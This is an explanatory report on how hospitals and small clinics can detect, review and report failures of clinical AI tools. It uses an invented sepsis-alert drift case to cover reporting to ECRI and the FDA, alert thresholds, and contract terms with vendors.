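Public documents rarely supply the missing information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found that manufacturers had reported no safety assessment for 72% of them.

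### How hospitals report AI errors

In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, expanded its reporting network to cover AI errors and near misses (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Hospitals and clinicians can report for free and in confidence. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, other hospitals and regulators about hazards. A hospital may therefore learn that others have had the same failure, although ECRI can't force a vendor to hand over records.

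ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures are shares of respondents, not error rates, and may be skewed because people who had seen a problem may have been more likely to respond. The 35% is the most worrying figure, because it is part of these people's job to find out about such errors.

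Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, manages more than 100 algorithms. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes how Duke was adding a flag to its safety reports so that staff can mark events that involved AI. Problems that don't affect safety go to a separate inbox. Clinicians who understand AI help review the flagged events. They work with the people responsible for the tool on a root cause analysis, but reach their own conclusion.

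MedStar Health, another American system, has a similar flag. Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors research, calls the flag "a weak solution" because staff may blame a problem on something other than the AI. He also cites simulations in which 75% of doctors missed an error in a message that AI had drafted for a patient.

Reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, contain little that another hospital could learn from. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. No report gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't indicate whether a health professional had sent it. The FDA sorts reports into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, which suits a broken pump better than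 an alert that slowly becomes less accurate. Two reports were classed as deaths, and both deaths appeared unrelated to the device.

Deployers know more than anyone else about how people use a tool, and that knowledge matters. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled. Of the 31 devices with reported problems of use, 39% were recalled, compared with 4% of the rest. After adjustment for other features, the estimated risk of recall was still about three times as high for devices with these problems, but the plausible range just included no difference.

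No hospital appears to have published results from reviewing AI cases at its morbidity and mortality conference. The conference would suit these cases because it already brings together the records and the clinicians. A hospital could start by asking in every case, whatever the suspected cause, whether an AI tool had produced anything that staff read or relied on, which would catch some events that nobody had thought to flag.

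### A sepsis alert that stops warning

Suppose a patient dies of sepsis and the hospital's alert never went off because her risk score peaked at 21, below the threshold of 25. This case proves little on its own, because even a working alert misses many patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model at four American health systems and compared the sites at thresholds that missed 40% of sepsis patients.

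The reviewers therefore need to check whether the alert has drifted, meaning that it has become less accurate as patients, records or medical practice changed. They can do this without the vendor if the hospital has kept the alert's scores. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how researchers evaluated Epic's model on 77,000 patients by retrieving the scores it had already given them.

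The reviewers should count only warnings that came before doctors suspected sepsis. In the Michigan study, a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without it 87% of the time, but that figure included scores from the whole hospital stay, some of which came too late to be useful. The scores may also have partly reflected the doctors' suspicions. Wong and colleagues note that the first version of the tool used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors who suspect sepsis prescribe antibiotics.

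The search for sepsis patients also shouldn't depend on the alert. Wong and colleagues identified them partly by their cultures and antibiotics, which leaves out patients whom doctors never treated for infection. A hospital worried that the alert sometimes fails to fire should also review the records of patients who died.

In this invented case, the alert caught 120 of 200 sepsis patients last year (60%) but 42 of 100 in the past six months. If its true detection rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in 1,000.

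The cause of a failure may lie in the hospital. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues imitated commercial sepsis models using records from a Boston hospital. They trained one on patients from 2008–2010 and measured how well it ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its score fell from 0.729 to 0.525 by 2017–2019. In 2015 the hospital had switched to new diagnosis codes that the model had never seen. The score of a model built without the codes fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. Staff had also begun to take fewer samples early in a patient's stay, which delayed the recorded onset of sepsis. The commercial models may have behaved differently, but a hospital should check what it has changed itself before it blames changes made by the vendor.

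The reviewers list those changes and find that the laboratory replaced its computer system six months ago. Since then, white blood cell counts have reached the alert for only 61% of patients, down from 97%. That is a strong lead, but the hospital doesn't know how the model handles a missing count.

| Question | What the hospital can establish alone | What it must ask the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the alert got worse?** | The share of sepsis patients it caught, month by month | Whether other customers have seen the same decline |
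| **Did the model change?** | Any date on which scores shifted suddenly | The version history, including changes to settings |
| **Did its inputs change?** | Missing results, new codes, a different mix of patients | How the model treats a missing result |
| **Would it have warned with complete data?** | Usually nothing | A replay of the patient's data with the count restored |
| **Did staff see the alerts and respond?** | Alert records, rotas and interviews | Usually nothing |

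Suppose the vendor runs the replay and the patient's score rises from 21 to 33. That would explain why the alert missed her, but not necessarily why it missed the other 57 patients. If restoring the counts also lifts 17 of those patients above 25, the alert would have caught 60 of 100, the same as last year, and the missing counts would account for the whole decline.

### Changes the hospital can make itself

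Repairing the link to the laboratory is the obvious remedy, but it may take weeks. In the meantime the hospital could lower the threshold. These invented figures show what that might cost for every 100 patients with sepsis:

| | Sepsis patients flagged | Other patients flagged | Flagged patients who have sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Last year, threshold 25** | 60 | 340 | 15% |
| **Now, threshold 25** | 42 | 270 | 13% |
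| **Now, threshold 18** | 60 | 540 | 10% |

The lower threshold catches 18 more patients with sepsis and flags 270 more without it. It catches as many patients as last year, but with 200 more false alarms. If every score had dropped by the same amount, lowering the threshold would have restored last year's results. The extra false alarms mean that the model has become worse at distinguishing patients who have sepsis from those who don't, which changing the threshold can't correct.

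Hospitals have to work out the right threshold for themselves. In Wong and colleagues' study, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis patients ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. False alarms are a burden even when the model works well. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, only 14.5% of the patients flagged at a threshold of 25 later developed sepsis.

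For a better-targeted manual check, a nurse could examine every patient whose white cell count hasn't reached the alert. If the hospital admits 3,000 patients in six months, this means about six ten-minute checks a day, or an hour of staff time. The hospital might keep a similar check after the repair, because Epic's second version can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study were in that situation.

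**A hospital can also withdraw the alert.** One hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts when COVID-19 changed their pattern, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The usual problem then was too many alerts. Nurses in Michigan found the number untenable, according to University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

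Deciding whether to withdraw an alert is harder when it warns too rarely, because some of its warnings are still right. Suppose that nurses working without an alert recognise 70 of 100 sepsis patients early. With the alert, they respond to every warning but recognise only half of the patients it misses, partly because the lack of a warning reassures them. Last year the alert caught 60 patients and the nurses recognised 20 of the other 40, for a total of 80. Now the alert catches 42 and the nurses recognise 29 of the other 58, for a total of 71. That is only one more than they would recognise without the alert, which still produces hundreds of false alarms.

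A hospital can make this decision easier by setting a limit in advance. *AEGIS* describes a system for governing medical AI. In a demonstration on sepsis data, the system sends a model for clinical review if it catches fewer than 66% of cases and rejects it if it catches fewer than 65%. Those limits are too close together for a hospital with 100 cases, where chance alone can easily move the measured rate by five points. If the alert normally catches 60% of cases, a limit of 50% would cause a false alarm in only about 2% of six-month periods.

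### Contract terms that make a review possible

The hospital in the example depends on the vendor's goodwill for the replay. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in 2025. It advises hospitals to discuss during contract negotiations who will monitor a tool, and to set up channels for hearing about model changes and reporting problems to the vendor. It also recommends a right to audit vendors, but only on their use of data, so a hospital that copied this wording might still have no right to see why a model failed.

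The table lists contract terms based on this advice and three more that go beyond it. The details, such as the deadlines, are suggestions that nobody appears to have tested.

| Term | A workable version | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Log retention** | The vendor keeps inputs, outputs and version numbers for two years, and longer if the hospital opens a review | Proposal |
| **Notice of model changes** | 30 days for planned changes, the same day for urgent ones | Extends the guidance |
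| **Named vendor contact** | Someone with technical knowledge, who answers factual questions within five working days | Extends the guidance |
| **Duty to join reviews** | After a death or serious injury, the vendor sends someone who knows the model and runs the replays the group agrees on | Proposal |
| **Permission to share lessons** | The hospital may tell patients, ECRI and other customers what failed and what fixed it | Proposal |

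Vendors have reasons to resist joining reviews, because taking part is expensive for a company with hundreds of customers, replays may reveal trade secrets, and an engineer's frank answer could be used in a lawsuit. Requiring vendors to join only in serious cases would limit the expense, and letting them run the replays themselves would protect their trade secrets. The legal risk is harder to address, since the protections for hospital reviews may not extend to the vendor.

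Ratwani says vendors of electronic records typically use a "hold-harmless" clause that leaves the hospital liable, and he sees the same happening with AI. A vendor protected by such a clause has less to fear from joining a review, but also less reason to prevent the next failure. Ratwani wants vendors and hospitals to share responsibility.

Permission to share matters because other customers' systems may have the same fault. Price, in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, writes that errors in medical AI often go unnoticed, and that health systems have no obvious way to widely share those they do notice. They can now use ECRI's network to do so, unless the contract forbids it.

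### Deployers without a safety team

Small organisations have less bargaining power and fewer people to spare. In the 2024 survey, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in a larger system. Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* says that regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to detect drift, and that many health systems lack the expertise to do it routinely.

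A small group can run case reviews. An article from the American Academy of Family Physicians describes an eight-person board that chooses cases from family practices, looks for faults in the system and helps the practices make changes. Its members' only training is some instruction and a reading list. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise organisations to use their existing structures, and to check tools that affect clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork.

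A clinic with six staff, or a small firm outside medicine, could reasonably do the following:

- Keep a one-page list of its AI tools, with a contact at each vendor and instructions for switching the tool off.
- Have one person compare ten outputs a month with the original records.
- Save the input, the output and the time on the day a failure comes to light, before the vendor updates the model or deletes its logs.
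- Discuss the case at an ordinary staff meeting, and give one person the job of making any change.
- Report the failure to the vendor and, in American healthcare, to ECRI.

Ten checks a month will reveal common errors but not rare ones, and drift is also hard to detect with so few cases. If the share of sepsis cases an alert catches fell from 60% to 42%, a hospital with ten sepsis patients in six months would expect it to catch about four of them. But an alert still catching 60% would catch four or fewer about one time in six.

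A small deployer should ask the vendor how the tool performs at similar organisations, or pool its figures with those of neighbouring organisations. If it can do neither, it should have someone do the most dangerous part of the task before seeing the AI's answer, or not use the tool for that task.
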